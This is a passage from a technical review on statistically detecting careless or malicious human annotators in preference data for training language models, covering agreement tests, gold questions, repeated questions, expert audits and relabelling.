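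Huang and colleagues judged the method by the performance of language models trained with it. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, Llama-3-8B beat an older version of GPT-4 43.7% of the time after ordinary direct preference optimization on MultiPref, and 46.6% with reliability weighting. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, though it rose on another benchmark. Some of the gain may come from leaving out doubtful comparisons, since the method removed 29% of MultiPref as ties, compared with 12% when every annotator's vote counted equally.

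Their second dataset shows why better models do not validate the individual scores. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues invented six, assigning the first label on every comparison to one, the second label to another, and so on. These six scored between 0.48 and 0.70. With one training method, weighting by these scores raised Llama's Arena-Hard score from 6.1% to 26.1%, still below the 36.9% it had scored before training. Huang and colleagues argue that use of the rating scale differs systematically across the six positions. Those differences may be enough to improve training, but the scores cannot describe any real person's reliability.

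### Weighting AI judges

AI judges are easier to study than human workers because every judge can rate every item. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combined ratings from panels of five language models drawn at random from a pool of ten. The models rated summaries, dialogue responses and translations from three benchmarks that also had human ratings. AGORA estimates how sharply each judge's ratings rise with an item's quality and gives more weight to judges whose ratings rise more sharply. The table shows the correlation between the combined ratings and the human ones, using 50 items or all of them.

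| Method | Summaries, 50 | All 1,600 | Dialogue, 50 | All 360 | Translations, 50 | All 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| Average without the judge who agrees least | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

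The Dawid–Skene model did worse than a simple average on all three benchmarks when it had 50 items, but better when it had all of them. On a five-point scale, it has to estimate 20 numbers for each judge, while AGORA estimates five because it uses the order of the ratings.

Ahn also proves, in a simplified model, that the number of items AGORA needs to beat a simple average grows with the inverse square of the variation in the judges' reliability. If the judges differ half as much, it needs about four times as many. This may partly explain why majority vote is hard to beat in real crowds, where many workers are about equally good.

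The correlations in the table measure the combined ratings, not AGORA's estimate for each judge. The third row comes closer to testing individuals. Leaving out the judge who agreed least with the others improved the average on every benchmark, even with 50 items, so the judge with the lowest agreement tended to be worth removing. But each judge had 200 overlaps with the rest of the panel on those 50 items, twice as many as a member of the team of 100 and a hundred times as many as a typical worker in the open crowd.

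## How many overlapping labels single out one malicious worker?

To turn an estimate of a worker's reliability into a decision, the developer sets a cut-off, such as a rate of agreement with peers below which a worker is investigated. Any cut-off can produce a false alarm, which is flagging an honest worker who had bad luck, or a miss, which is clearing a bad worker. The test's power is its chance of catching a bad worker.

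### A test that counts agreements

Suppose honest workers agree with each other 73% of the time, and the developer checks a suspect's labels only against those of honest peers, using a different comparison for each peer. The number of agreements follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. For a worker whose labels an expert repeats, Liu and colleagues prove that the total number of agreements contains all the information about the worker's effort that the individual matches provide. At a given false-alarm rate, no test based on those matches has more power than comparing the total with a cut-off. The same reasoning applies when honest peers replace the expert.

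Let p₀ be the honest workers' agreement rate and p₁ the suspect's. The number of overlaps the test needs is approximately

n = [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, z_α is 3.09, because a normally distributed result falls more than 3.09 standard errors below its mean one time in a thousand. For 90% power, z_β is 1.28. The cut-off must be 3.09 standard errors below the honest rate and 1.28 standard errors above the suspect's, and n is the smallest number of overlaps at which both margins fit in the gap between the two rates. For a random clicker, (3.09 × 0.444 + 1.28 × 0.5)/0.23 = 8.75, and squaring this and rounding up gives 77 overlaps.

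| Suspect | Agreement with honest peers | Overlaps needed | Overlaps needed if honest workers agree only 63% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverter | 27% | 18 | 66 |
| Random clicker | 50% | 77 | 270 |
| Reverses 25% of labels | 61.5% | 300 | 1,070 |
| Reverses 10% of labels | 68.4% | 1,830 | 6,600 |
| Reverses 5% of labels | 70.7% | 7,200 | 26,500 |

A worker who reverses a share f of labels agrees with peers f × 46 percentage points less often than an honest worker does. Halving f halves this gap and roughly quadruples the number of overlapping labels needed to detect the worker. Detecting someone who reverses 1% of labels would take about 180,000 overlaps, more than most workers will ever have.

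The last column shows how the number of overlaps needed depends on the honest workers' agreement rate. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers 63% of the time. At that rate, a random clicker is only 13 points below the honest workers' rate instead of 23, so the developer needs more than three times as many overlaps.

These figures are best cases. They use the normal approximation, which understates how often extreme results occur in small samples. An exact binomial calculation gives 21 overlaps for the inverter instead of 18, and 83 for the clicker instead of 77. The formula also assumes that the developer knows the honest agreement rate exactly. With 5,000 repeated comparisons, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. That error hardly matters when looking for a clicker, but it matters more for a worker who reverses 5% of labels, whose agreement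 rate is only 2.3 points below the honest rate.

### What the team and the crowd can detect

Each member of the team of 100 has about 100 overlapping labels. An exact test with a false-alarm rate below 0.1% flags anyone who agrees with peers on 58 or fewer of them.

| Team member | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| Honest, right 84% of the time | 0.08% |
| Reverses 10% of labels | 2% |
| Honest, right 75% of the time | 4% |
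| Reverses 25% of labels | 27% |
| Random clicker | 96% |
| Inverter | Over 99.9% |

The team therefore has enough overlapping labels to detect an inverter or a clicker, but not a careful saboteur who reverses one label in ten. The test is about twice as likely to flag an honest worker of middling skill as it is to flag that saboteur.

If the developer already suspects one person, relabeling that person's work is much cheaper than adding overlap for everybody. Giving every team member 1,830 overlaps would mean repeating over 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons. Having three colleagues each relabel all 1,050 of the suspect's comparisons would take about 3,150 labels and cost $300 to $2,200 at the prices quoted earlier.

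That would give the suspect 3,150 overlaps, but they are worth fewer than the formula assumes. When the suspect gets a comparison wrong, all three colleagues are likely to disagree at once, so their verdicts partly repeat each other. With 73% agreement, the results for two peers on the same comparison have a correlation of about 0.32. If m peers check each comparison, the developer should therefore divide the number of overlaps by

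1 + 0.32(m − 1)

The 3,150 overlaps then count as about 1,900, roughly enough to detect a worker who reverses 10% of labels. MultiPref's workers average 550 overlaps each, from three peers on each comparison. If they agreed 73% of the time, those overlaps would count as about 340, enough to detect a clicker and just enough to detect someone who reverses a quarter of labels. HelpSteer3-Preference's 38 overlaps would count as 29, enough to detect only an inverter.

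In the open crowd of 5,000, a typical worker has two overlaps, which is too few for the test because 7% of honest workers would disagree on both by chance. It takes at least six overlaps for the chance of an honest worker disagreeing every time to fall below 0.1%. Buying more labels on the same comparisons would not be enough to catch clickers either. By the formula, detecting one with an answer key takes about 27 labels, and these workers have only 21 each.

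A saboteur who targets one subject may be easier to catch. Suppose the subject makes up 5% of comparisons and the saboteur reverses every label on it. Across all subjects, the saboteur reverses 5% of labels, which takes about 7,200 overlaps to detect. On that subject alone, the saboteur is an inverter, and 21 overlaps are enough. A random selection of about 420 overlaps would include that many. But the developer has to know which subject to examine, or test many and accept more false alarms.

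### When malicious workers are rare

When malicious workers are rare, a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can still flag more honest workers than malicious ones. Suppose one worker in 1,000 is malicious and clicks at random. Among 10,000 workers, the test would catch nine of the ten malicious ones and flag about ten of the 9,990 honest ones, so slightly more than half of the flags would be false.

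With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the test would flag an average of 0.1 honest workers instead of ten, so about 99% of flags would be correct. In the formula, z_α rises from 3.09 to 4.26, and the number of overlaps needed for a clicker rises from 77 to 122. The increase is only 45 because the chance of an extreme result falls very quickly as n grows. But the normal approximation is least accurate for such extreme results. With 122 overlaps and the cut-off it gives, the true false-alarm rate is about 3 in 100,000.

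The base rate also depends on why the developer is testing someone. If a colleague's tip suggests a 10% chance that a worker is clicking at random, only about 1% of such flags would be false, even at the 0.1% setting. Testing everybody repeatedly makes false flags more common. At that setting, a developer who tested an honest team of 100 on fresh labels every week would expect about five false flags a year. Testing each member separately on 50 subjects would produce about five in a single round.

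How far the worker falls below the cut-off also matters, so a developer who records only whether the worker failed the test loses useful information. With 100 overlaps, a score of 58 agreements is about 50 times as likely from a clicker as from an honest worker. If one worker in 1,000 is a clicker, a worker with that score still has only a 5% probability of being one. The probability rises to about 50% at 55 agreements and over 99% at 50.

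### Confidence intervals without known answers

A confidence interval for a worker's error rate is more informative than a pass or fail. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) compares a worker who got one of three tasks wrong with one who got ten of 30 wrong. Both have an estimated error rate of 33%. At 95% confidence, the Wilson score interval, a standard formula for proportions, runs from 6% to 79% for the first worker and from 19% to 51% for the second. This evidence is far too weak to justify firing the first worker, and even the second could have a true error rate of 19%, only slightly worse than an honest colleague with a rate of 16%.

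In that example the correct answers are known. Joglekar and colleagues' method doesn't need them, because it uses the triangle identity to calculate error rates from the agreement rates among three workers. It puts an interval around each agreement rate and uses those intervals to calculate a range for each error rate. With more than three workers, it splits the suspect's peers into two groups and treats each group's majority vote as one worker's answer. In simulations with three workers and 400 tasks, its estimates of the error rates were off by 3.5 percentage points on average, about the same as EM's, compared with 6.3 for counting disagreements with the majority.

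This first version required every worker to label every item. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran's follow-up, *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014), lets workers skip items. It forms many triangles of workers that include the suspect, estimates the suspect's error rate from each, and gives more weight to the more precise estimates. It also accounts for the positive correlation between agreement rates that involve the same worker, which makes the intervals up to 40% narrower than before. If three workers are each right 84% of the time and share 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for each one's accuracy extends about 10 percentage points either way.

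If each worker labels half as many tasks, two workers share a quarter as many, so the interval becomes about twice as wide. In the team of 100, pairs share too few comparisons for triangles to help, so the developer has to pool each member's overlaps with all peers. If a member agrees with peers on 73 of 100 overlaps and the peers are right 84% of the time, the 95% interval for the member's accuracy runs from about 71% to 97%. With 58 agreements, the interval runs from 48% to 76%, which excludes the team's normal accuracy of 84% but includes the accuracy of both a random clicker and an honest worker who is right three-quarters of the time.

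Joglekar and colleagues assume that no worker is wrong more than half the time, so their formula can miss saboteurs. The triangle identity does not determine the sign of θ, and the formula therefore gives a worker who inverts labels an error rate of 16%, the same as an honest worker's. The developer has to check separately whether the worker agrees with peers less than half the time.

On three real datasets, the follow-up's confidence intervals contained workers' measured error rates about as often as they should, except at high confidence levels, where the intervals were too narrow. Joglekar and colleagues fixed most of this problem by first removing everyone who disagreed with the majority more than 40% of the time. That makes sense for measuring ordinary workers, but it also removes the workers most likely to be malicious.

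They also tested using the intervals to decide when to dismiss workers. The ordinary rule dismisses a worker whose estimated error rate is above a threshold, while the conservative rule waits until the lower end of the interval is above it. In a simulation with 30 rounds of 25 tasks, the two rules did about equally well when the threshold was ideal, but the conservative rule usually did better when the threshold was badly chosen. The penalties were arbitrary, at 5 for dismissing a good worker and 3 for keeping a poor one, so a developer who fears sabotage might reach a different conclusion.

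### When peers share errors or are also bad

The test assumes that honest workers make their mistakes independently. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, show what happens to the agreement formula when they don't:

P(agree) = (1 + θᵢθⱼ)/2 + 2 Cov(εᵢ, εⱼ)

Here εᵢ is worker i's chance of error on a particular comparison, and the covariance is positive if the two workers tend to err on the same comparisons. Hard comparisons or a shared taste for long answers can cause this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether labels shift systematically with the rater's state during annotation, which would also create shared errors if many raters worked under the same conditions.

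When workers share errors, a clicker is easier to detect, but an accurate worwho doesn't share those errors can also look suspicious. Suppose most of the team has a common bias that gives their errors a covariance of 0.03. Each member is right 84% of the time, and they agree with each other 79% of the time. A clicker still agrees with them 50% of the time, so the number of overlaps needed to detect one falls from 77 to 43. But a worker who is just as accurate and lacks the bias agrees with the others only 73% of the time. With about 930 overlaps, the test would flag this worker nine times out of ten.

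Bad peers have the opposite effect because they lower honest workers' agreement rate. The table shows how many overlaps the test needs if some of the suspect's peers are inverters.

| Share of peers who are inverters | Agreement rate of an honest worker | Overlaps to detect a clicker | Overlaps to detect an inverter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 77 | 18 |
| 10% | 68% | About 130 | About 30 |
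| 25% | 62% | About 350 | About 85 |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Bad workers who copy each other are even harder to detect. Suppose ten of the 100 workers all submit the same random clicks. Each of them always agrees with the other nine, so their agreement rate rises from 50% to about 55%, while the honest workers' rate falls to about 71%. The number of overlaps needed to catch one of them roughly doubles, from 77 to 160.

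Kleindessner and Awasthi's algorithm can estimate everyone's error rate even if almost half the workers collude in any way. At least two more than half the workers must fit the one-coin model and be better than chance. If exactly half do, the honest and colluding groups can swap places without changing any agreement rate. This protection comes with a very weak guarantee. The error in a worker's estimated accuracy is at most proportional to the fourth root of the largest error in any pair's agreement rate. The error in agreement rates shrinks with the square root of the number of shared comparisons, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many comparisons. On real data, the algorithm uses only pairs of workers who share at least three comparisons, and only about 8% of the pairs in the team of 100 do.

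*Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (2018) simulated 100 workers and varied the share of adversaries from none to half. When each worker had 100 labels, the Dawid–Skene model inferred the correct answers accurately even when nearly half the workers were adversaries. With two or ten labels per worker, its accuracy fell almost to chance. A method that cannot recover the answers is unlikely to identify the workers who corrupted them. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) shows that a developer can manage without an honest majority but must then judge some of the items personally.

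### Unusual, unreliable or malicious?

An ordinary honest worker would rarely fail the agreement test. Before calling a worker who fails it unreliable, the developer also needs reason to believe that the peers are right when they disagree with the worker. Calling the worker malicious requires evidence of the worker's intent.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found that many unreliable workers do not stand out from other workers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered still included the labels of known spammers. One was DICES-350, whose creators had classified 19 of the 123 raters as spammers. The other was a survey of crowdworkers' opinions about their own jobs, with 40 spammers among 207 people. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators with three common filters, including average agreement with other annotators, and removed those at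 the bottom.

Most spammers' labels looked like everybody else's. The few who stood out tended to give the same answer every time rather than answer at random, and someone who always picks the most popular answer can agree with peers quite often. On DICES-350, two of the filters identified spammers slightly better than removing nobody, provided they removed only the lowest 2–4% of raters. On the opinion survey, no filter beat removing nobody. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine annotators, because the filters were discarding people with minority opinions. The survey is an extreme case, since questions about a person's own experience have no shared correct answer. The filters should work better on comparisons with a clear difference in quality.

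Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, try to find adversaries directly by looking for unusual patterns of labels. When workers' labels conflict, one of their algorithms gives each side a penalty of 1, split equally among the workers on that side. If four workers pick the first response and one picks the second, the four get ¼ each and the one gets the full penalty. When a comparison has only two labels and they conflict, both workers get the full penalty.

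On five real datasets, removing up to ten workers with the worst scores improved the accuracy of six methods for combining labels by an average of 9.8%. This is good evidence that the removed labels were harmful, but not that the workers intended harm. Jagabathula and colleagues say honest workers of low reliability are hard to distinguish from adversaries. They also prove that if honest workers never make mistakes, k clever adversaries can make themselves indistinguishable from k of the honest workers, so no method can tell the two groups apart better than guessing.

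A precise estimate of a worker's reliability does not show whether the worker is malicious. In Liu and colleagues' model, a worker considers some comparisons carefully and labels the rest at random. Someone who guesses on 20% of comparisons agrees with honest peers 68.4% of the time, exactly as often as someone who deliberately reverses 10% of labels. An honest worker who is right 77% of the time agrees with them at nearly the same rate. With 1,830 overlaps, the test would flag each of these three workers about 90% of the time.

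Suppose the developer tests 10,000 workers with 100 overlaps each and flags those with 58 or fewer agreements. Of these, 9,000 are honest and right 84% of the time, 890 are honest and right 75% of the time, 100 click at random to save effort, and ten are saboteurs who reverse a quarter of their labels. The test would flag about 140 people, of whom 96 would be clickers, 41 honest workers and three saboteurs. Most of the flags would help improve the data, but accusing a flagged worker of sabotage would be wrong 98% of the time.

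An inverter is the strongest case for malice, because nobody can be wrong 84% of the time by guessing. Such a worker must be able to tell which response is better, or be copying from someone who can. But the same labels could also come from an honest person who misread the instructions and marked the worse response each time, or from a software fault that swapped the two buttons. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) gives each worker a skill level and, separately, an honest or malicious intention. It identifies skilled workers by their agreement with each other on most tasks, since unskilled workers tend to answer arbitrarily. The paper also describes adversaries who give wrong answers only on the hardest tasks within their ability, where an honest worker would be most likely to slip.

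An honest annotator who applies a different standard can also look malicious. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may be consistent and sincere while measuring something other than what the developer intended. This annotator would disagree with peers mostly on particular kinds of comparison, as would a saboteur who targets one subject. Huang and colleagues write of annotators who give "noisy or adversarial" labels, and they don't need to separate the two to weight the data.

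Labels don't record why a worker chose them. If an honest worker and a saboteur have the same chance of giving each label on every comparison, their labels have the same distribution, so analyzing agreement can't separate them, however many labels overlap. Coyne notes that in Anthropic's early work, its team did not filter workers by agreement and banned only a small number, whose data was very poor. A developer can justify such a ban by the quality of the labels, without deciding whether the worker meant to do harm.

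## What can replace overlapping labels?

A developer can check a worker without asking peers to label the same comparisons. The developer can have an expert review some of the labels, mix in questions with known answers, ask the worker the same question twice, or predict the right answer from what is known about the two responses. The table uses the previous section's formula to show how many checks each method needs for a 0.1% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of catching the bad worker. Honest workers are right on 84% of ordinary comparisons, and the two 95% pass rates are assumptions.

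| Check | Honest worker's pass rate | Checks to catch a random clicker | Checks to catch a worker who reverses a random 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with peers who are right 84% of the time | 73% | 77 | 1,830 |
| Agreement with an expert who is right 95% of the time | 81% | 38 | 850 |
| Questions with known, obvious answers | 95% | 9 | 155 |
| The same comparison twice | 95% | 9 | 55 |
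| Picking the response from the stronger of two models | 74% | 70 | 1,650 |
| Agreement with a predictive model that is right 75% of the time | 67% | 150 | 3,700 |

Known answers and repeated questions need the fewest checks, but they are also the easiest for a saboteur to pass.

### Expert audits

In an audit, an expert labels a random sample of the comparisons that the worker has already labelled, and the developer counts the matches. Liu and colleagues model a worker who considers each comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise guesses. The expert and the worker then agree at an expected rate of

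P(agree) = (1 + c̄η)/2

where c̄ measures how clearly the expert and a careful worker prefer the same responses. For a single comparison, the measure is 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), where p is the probability that a careful worker picks the first response and pₑ is the probability that the expert does. If both are 95%, it equals 0.81, but if both are 60%, it is only 0.04. Averaging over all comparisons gives c̄.

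They prove that no method based on n such matches can guarantee an expected error in η below a constant times 1/(|c̄|√n). Halving c̄ therefore quadruples the number of audits needed. By this bound, 60–40 comparisons take about 400 times as many audits as 95–5 comparisons to reach the same precision.

Liu and colleagues also calculated a best case, in which the test uses the exact split of opinion in the population on every comparison. Even then, distinguishing a worker who is always careful from one who sometimes guesses required 100 to 500 audited labels per worker on three of four preference datasets (PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra). Skywork, where most preferences are clear, required far fewer. Liu and colleagues consider weekly audits of this size infeasible if each worker labels 1,000 comparisons a week, because a company that could afford the audits could have the experts do the labelling.

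That objection applies to monitoring everybody every week, but auditing one suspect is affordable. If an expert earns $60 an hour and spends two minutes on each comparison, auditing 500 comparisons costs $1,000. An audit also works when much of the crowd is dishonest, because it doesn't rely on other workers' labels. Its main weakness is that if the expert's preferences have little in common with those of ordinary workers, c̄ is near zero and careful workers look like guessers.

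### Gold questions

The developer can also choose the test comparisons instead of sampling them. A gold question is a comparison whose answer the developer already knows, mixed in with the workers' ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derive two requirements for gold questions. Nearly everyone who reads the question carefully should give the same answer, which makes c̄ large, and the question should look like the others, so that workers can't save their effort for the test. They used a reward model to find suitable comparisons and tried them on workers recruited through the website Prolific. These questions revealed the workers' behaviour better than instructed manipulation checks, a traditional survey technique for catching careless readers.

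It takes very few gold questions to catch a clicker. The table's figure of nine is slightly too low, because the formula is inaccurate for such small samples, but 14 is enough. If honest workers get each question right 95% of the time, flagging anyone who gets nine or fewer of the 14 right catches 91% of clickers and wrongly flags only 0.04% of honest workers. The developer can reuse the questions for every worker, so preparing them costs little per person. However, each answer uses paid time without adding training data, and workers may tell each other the answers.

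Saboteurs can pass more easily because the questions with the most certain answers are also the most obvious. A worker who reverses labels only on less obvious questions, or only on one subject, may get every gold question right. Entrance exams have a similar weakness. Karger and colleagues point out that passing one doesn't guarantee that a worker will try hard afterwards, and that the exam adds to the cost.

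A developer can also use gold questions to decide pay. Suppose workers choose how much effort to put in and earn a bonus for passing. The developer does worse than if it could observe effort directly, and this loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) as the number of questions n grows. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, when pay is proportional to measured quality. These incentives may help with tired or careless workers, but someone who wants to damage the model may not care about a bonus.

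### Asking the same worker twice

A worker can also serve as their own peer. The developer shows some comparisons a second time, preferably long enough after the first for the worker to have forgotten the answer. Liu and colleagues assume that the two answers match with probability 1 − δ/2 if the worker takes care and ½ if the worker guesses, so

P(same answer) = (1 + η(1 − δ))/2

The lower bound on the error in η is now a constant times 1/((1 − δ)√n), with 1 − δ in place of c̄. This bound is often lower, because people can disagree with each other and still be consistent themselves. If the population is split 60–40 but everyone sticks to their own view, c̄ is 0.04 and 1 − δ is 1. In Liu and colleagues' calculations, repeats outperformed expert audits over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on PKU, where preferences were vaguest. The advantage depends on δ, and they tried several values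 of it. Each repeat costs only as much as an ordinary label.

Liu and colleagues' model includes careless workers but not malicious ones. Suppose a careful worker reverses a random share f of labels and decides afresh each time. The answers then match with probability

P(same answer) = [1 + (1 − δ)(1 − 2f)²]/2

With δ = 0.1, an honest worker repeats an answer 95% of the time, compared with 79% for a worker who reverses 10% of labels. An exact calculation shows that about 70 repeats are enough to tell the two apart.

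But the squared factor is 1 both for f = 0 and for f = 1, so an inverter passes as easily as an honest worker. Anyone who follows a fixed rule also passes, for example by reversing every label on one subject or always choosing the longer response. A saboteur with a particular aim probably follows such a rule. Someone who always clicks the left-hand button passes too, unless the developer swaps the positions of the two responses the second time.

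Honest workers can also give inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM annotator who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, they found that the same person's ratings of two paraphrases of a prompt differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Inconsistencies occurred even among people who passed attention checks, and personal traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes shifts in judgment, which would also make repeated answers differ.

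In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half. This helps explain why removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of the majority harm verdicts. The scale's upper limit may account for part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, since someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering improves reward models.

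### Predicting the better response

Audits, gold questions and repeats all require extra answers. Without those answers, single labels are informative about an annotator's reliability only if the developer has another way to predict which response is better.

The simplest predictor is the source of each response. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, wanted to use the choices that ordinary users make when a chatbot shows them two answers. Gold questions and repeats don't suit these users, who write their own prompts. Cai and Li instead take one response from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. If careful users prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, then a user who takes care with probability η picks it with probability

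½ + η(μ − ½)

This formula alone cannot separate η from μ. A careful user (η = 1) with μ = 0.6 picks the stronger model 60% of the time, and so does a mostly careless one (η = 0.2) with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest estimating μ from a few tens of expert labels. An error in μ distorts everyone's estimated η by the same factor, so it does not change the ranking of users. This holds only if μ is the same for all of them, and a user whose prompts happen to suit the weaker model will look careless.

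Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 labels each, using a reward model to play the careful user, and trained a language model on the choices. They compared the trained model's responses with those it gave before training:

| μ | Win rate, all users' labels | Win rate, without the 20% who seemed least careful | Win rate, selecting by true carefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
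| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Careless users are easy to find when one of the two models is far better, but users' choices contain no information about care when the models are equally good. Cai and Li warn that comparisons between very unequal models may be less useful for training. Cai and Li's model doesn't allow for inverters, though an inverter would stand out by usually preferring the weaker of the two models being compared.

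Khetan and colleagues predict the answer from the item itself, so workers can be compared on similar items instead of the same ones. Their method trains a classifier on all the workers' labels, with one label per item, and scores each worker by how often their labels match its predictions. It then retrains the classifier, giving more weight to high-scoring workers' labels, and scores the workers again. Two rounds were enough in their experiments. The method works because random errors partly cancel across many similar items, so the classifier learns the pattern that reliable workers share.

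In one simulation, 100 workers each labeled about 500 images, giving 50,000 images one label apiece. The final classifier did nearly as well as one trained using every worker's true error rates. But each simulated worker was either perfect or a random clicker, and with ten possible labels, a clicker is right only 10% of the time. Clickers are harder to spot among preference labels because they are right half the time. On real labels of objects in photographs, the method's classifier did only slightly better than ordinary EM's, with an F1 score (1 is perfect) of 0.451 compared with 0.447. That test did not measure the quality of the reliability estimates.

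Khetan and colleagues' theorem covers tasks with two equally common answers and workers who are right more than half the time on average. Its bound on the error in a worker's estimated accuracy is at least 16 times the error rate of the best available classifier, so it guarantees an error below 10 percentage points only if that classifier is wrong on fewer than 0.6% of items. The theorem's constants also require about 77 million labels per worker for a team of 100. These constants are surely too pessimistic, but the method still needs a good classifier, and preferences are hard to predict when careful people disagree.

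A reward model can still be useful because it can provide an imperfect comparison label for every item. Each member of the team of 100 has 1,050 labels to check against the model's. If the model is right 75% of the time, that is plenty to detect a clicker but too few to detect someone who reverses 10% of labels. The open crowd's 21 labels per worker are too few to detect either.

### When the predictive model has learned from the suspect

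These figures depend on the assumption that the model's mistakes are independent of the worker's, which may be false if the model learned from the worker's own labels. A large model can memorize labels and reproduce them. If it does this for 20% of its training labels, a clicker's agreement with it rises from 50% to 60% and an honest worker's from 67% to 74%, so the gap between them narrows.

A saboteur who labelled most of the comparisons on one subject causes a worse problem. The model learns the reversed answers as correct, so the saboteur looks reliable on that subject and honest colleagues look unreliable. Khetan and colleagues avoid memorization in their proof by using fresh data at each step, but fresh labels from the same saboteur would teach the model the same reversed answers.

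A better precaution is to exclude the suspect's labels from the training data of the model used to check them. The developer could divide the team into ten groups and train ten models, each without one group's labels, then check each group against the model trained without its labels. This doesn't protect against colluders in different groups or a bias that most workers share. If the suspect labelled nearly everything on a subject, the model will also have few other labels on that subject to train on.

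*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each label its own reliability weight. Because there are as many weights as labels, the data can't determine them without a further assumption. The method assumes that most comparisons are reliable and reduces the weight of the minority that don't fit. A developer could average these weights for each worker, but both sabotage and honest minority opinions would lower the average.

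Even a model trained on honest labels can leave the workers' reliability ambiguous. Suppose workers choose the first response 70% of the time on a certain kind of comparison. The first response may be better in 70% of them and the workers perfect, or it may be better in 90% and the workers have θ = 0.5. Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023) prove in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* that training the classifier and the confusion matrices together can resolve this if, for each possible answer, some annotator recognizes it almost perfectly and some item almost certainly has it. The method then recovers everything except which class is which. Unlike most of the theory, this result doesn't require annotators to err independently. But the number of labels required grows at least with the cube of the number of annotators, which means a million labels for 100 annotators, ignoring other factors.

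They also tested Khetan and colleagues' method. With 15 machine annotators, which each labelled about a tenth of 1,000 images of digits, it produced a classifier that was right 37% of the time, compared with 79% for one trained on majority votes. On real labels of music, however, it did best of all the methods tested, at 69% against 63% for majority votes.

Shejole and colleagues' method links workers through shared responses and doesn't need the text. But its guarantee for each EM step requires comparisons in proportion to the number of workers times the number of responses. Ignoring constants, 100 workers and 200,000 responses would require 20 million comparisons, about 200 times as many as the team has labelled.

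### Relabelling a suspect's comparisons

The developer can also create overlap just where it is needed, by sending a suspect's comparisons to other workers. A theorem by Karger and colleagues seems to suggest that this gains little. They allow the developer to decide what each new worker will label after seeing all the earlier answers. In the worst kind of crowd, the share of wrong labels is still at least

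½ exp(−Cℓq)

where C is a constant, ℓ is the average number of labels per comparison and q is the crowd quality. Their own algorithm, which assigns everything in advance, has an error of the same form when workers label enough comparisons each. Adaptive assignment can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor.

The theorem assumes that workers don't return. The developer can send doubtful comparisons to more people, but they are always new workers, so nothing learned about earlier workers helps in choosing them. The theorem also concerns errors in the final labels, not in the estimate of one worker's reliability.

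Even with strangers, adaptive assignment helps in some crowds. Suppose every worker is either perfect or answers at random. Karger and colleagues would divide 10,000 comparisons into 100 batches of 100 and give each batch to new workers until two of them agree on all 100 answers. Two workers answering at random would almost never agree on a whole batch, and the share of wrong labels goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows. But the method is useless when good workers make mistakes, because two people who are each right 84% of the time would agree on a whole batch only about once in 40 trillion attempts.

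In a stable team, the developer can use the results of earlier checks on a worker to decide whether to check that person again. A sequential test keeps a running ratio of how probable the results would be for a clicker to how probable they would be for an honest worker. Each agreement with a competent peer multiplies the ratio by 0.68, and each disagreement by 1.86. The developer clears the worker if the ratio falls below 0.1 and flags the worker if it exceeds 900. This gives roughly the same error rates as the fixed test, which by an exact calculation needs 83 overlaps per worker. On average, the developer can clear an honest worker after a little over 20 overlaps and flag a clicker after about 50.

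The developer can also have colleagues relabel only the comparisons where a predictive model contradicts the suspect. A model that is right 75% of the time would contradict about a third of the suspect's labels, and detecting a worker who reverses 10% of labels would then take about 890 overlaps instead of 1,830. The saving will be smaller if the model and the workers tend to be wrong on the same hard comparisons. Even an honest worker agrees with peers on only 59% of these selected comparisons, compared with 73% overall, so the developer also needs to have some trusted workers' contradicted labels redone as a baseline.

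A check on a suspected annotator should use newly relabelled comparisons and exclude the overlaps that raised the suspicion. In a team of 100 honest annotators with 100 overlaps each, the lowest scorer would typically agree with peers only about 62% of the time, through bad luck alone. On the new comparisons, that person's rate should return to about 73%, while the rate of someone clicking at random should stay near 50%.

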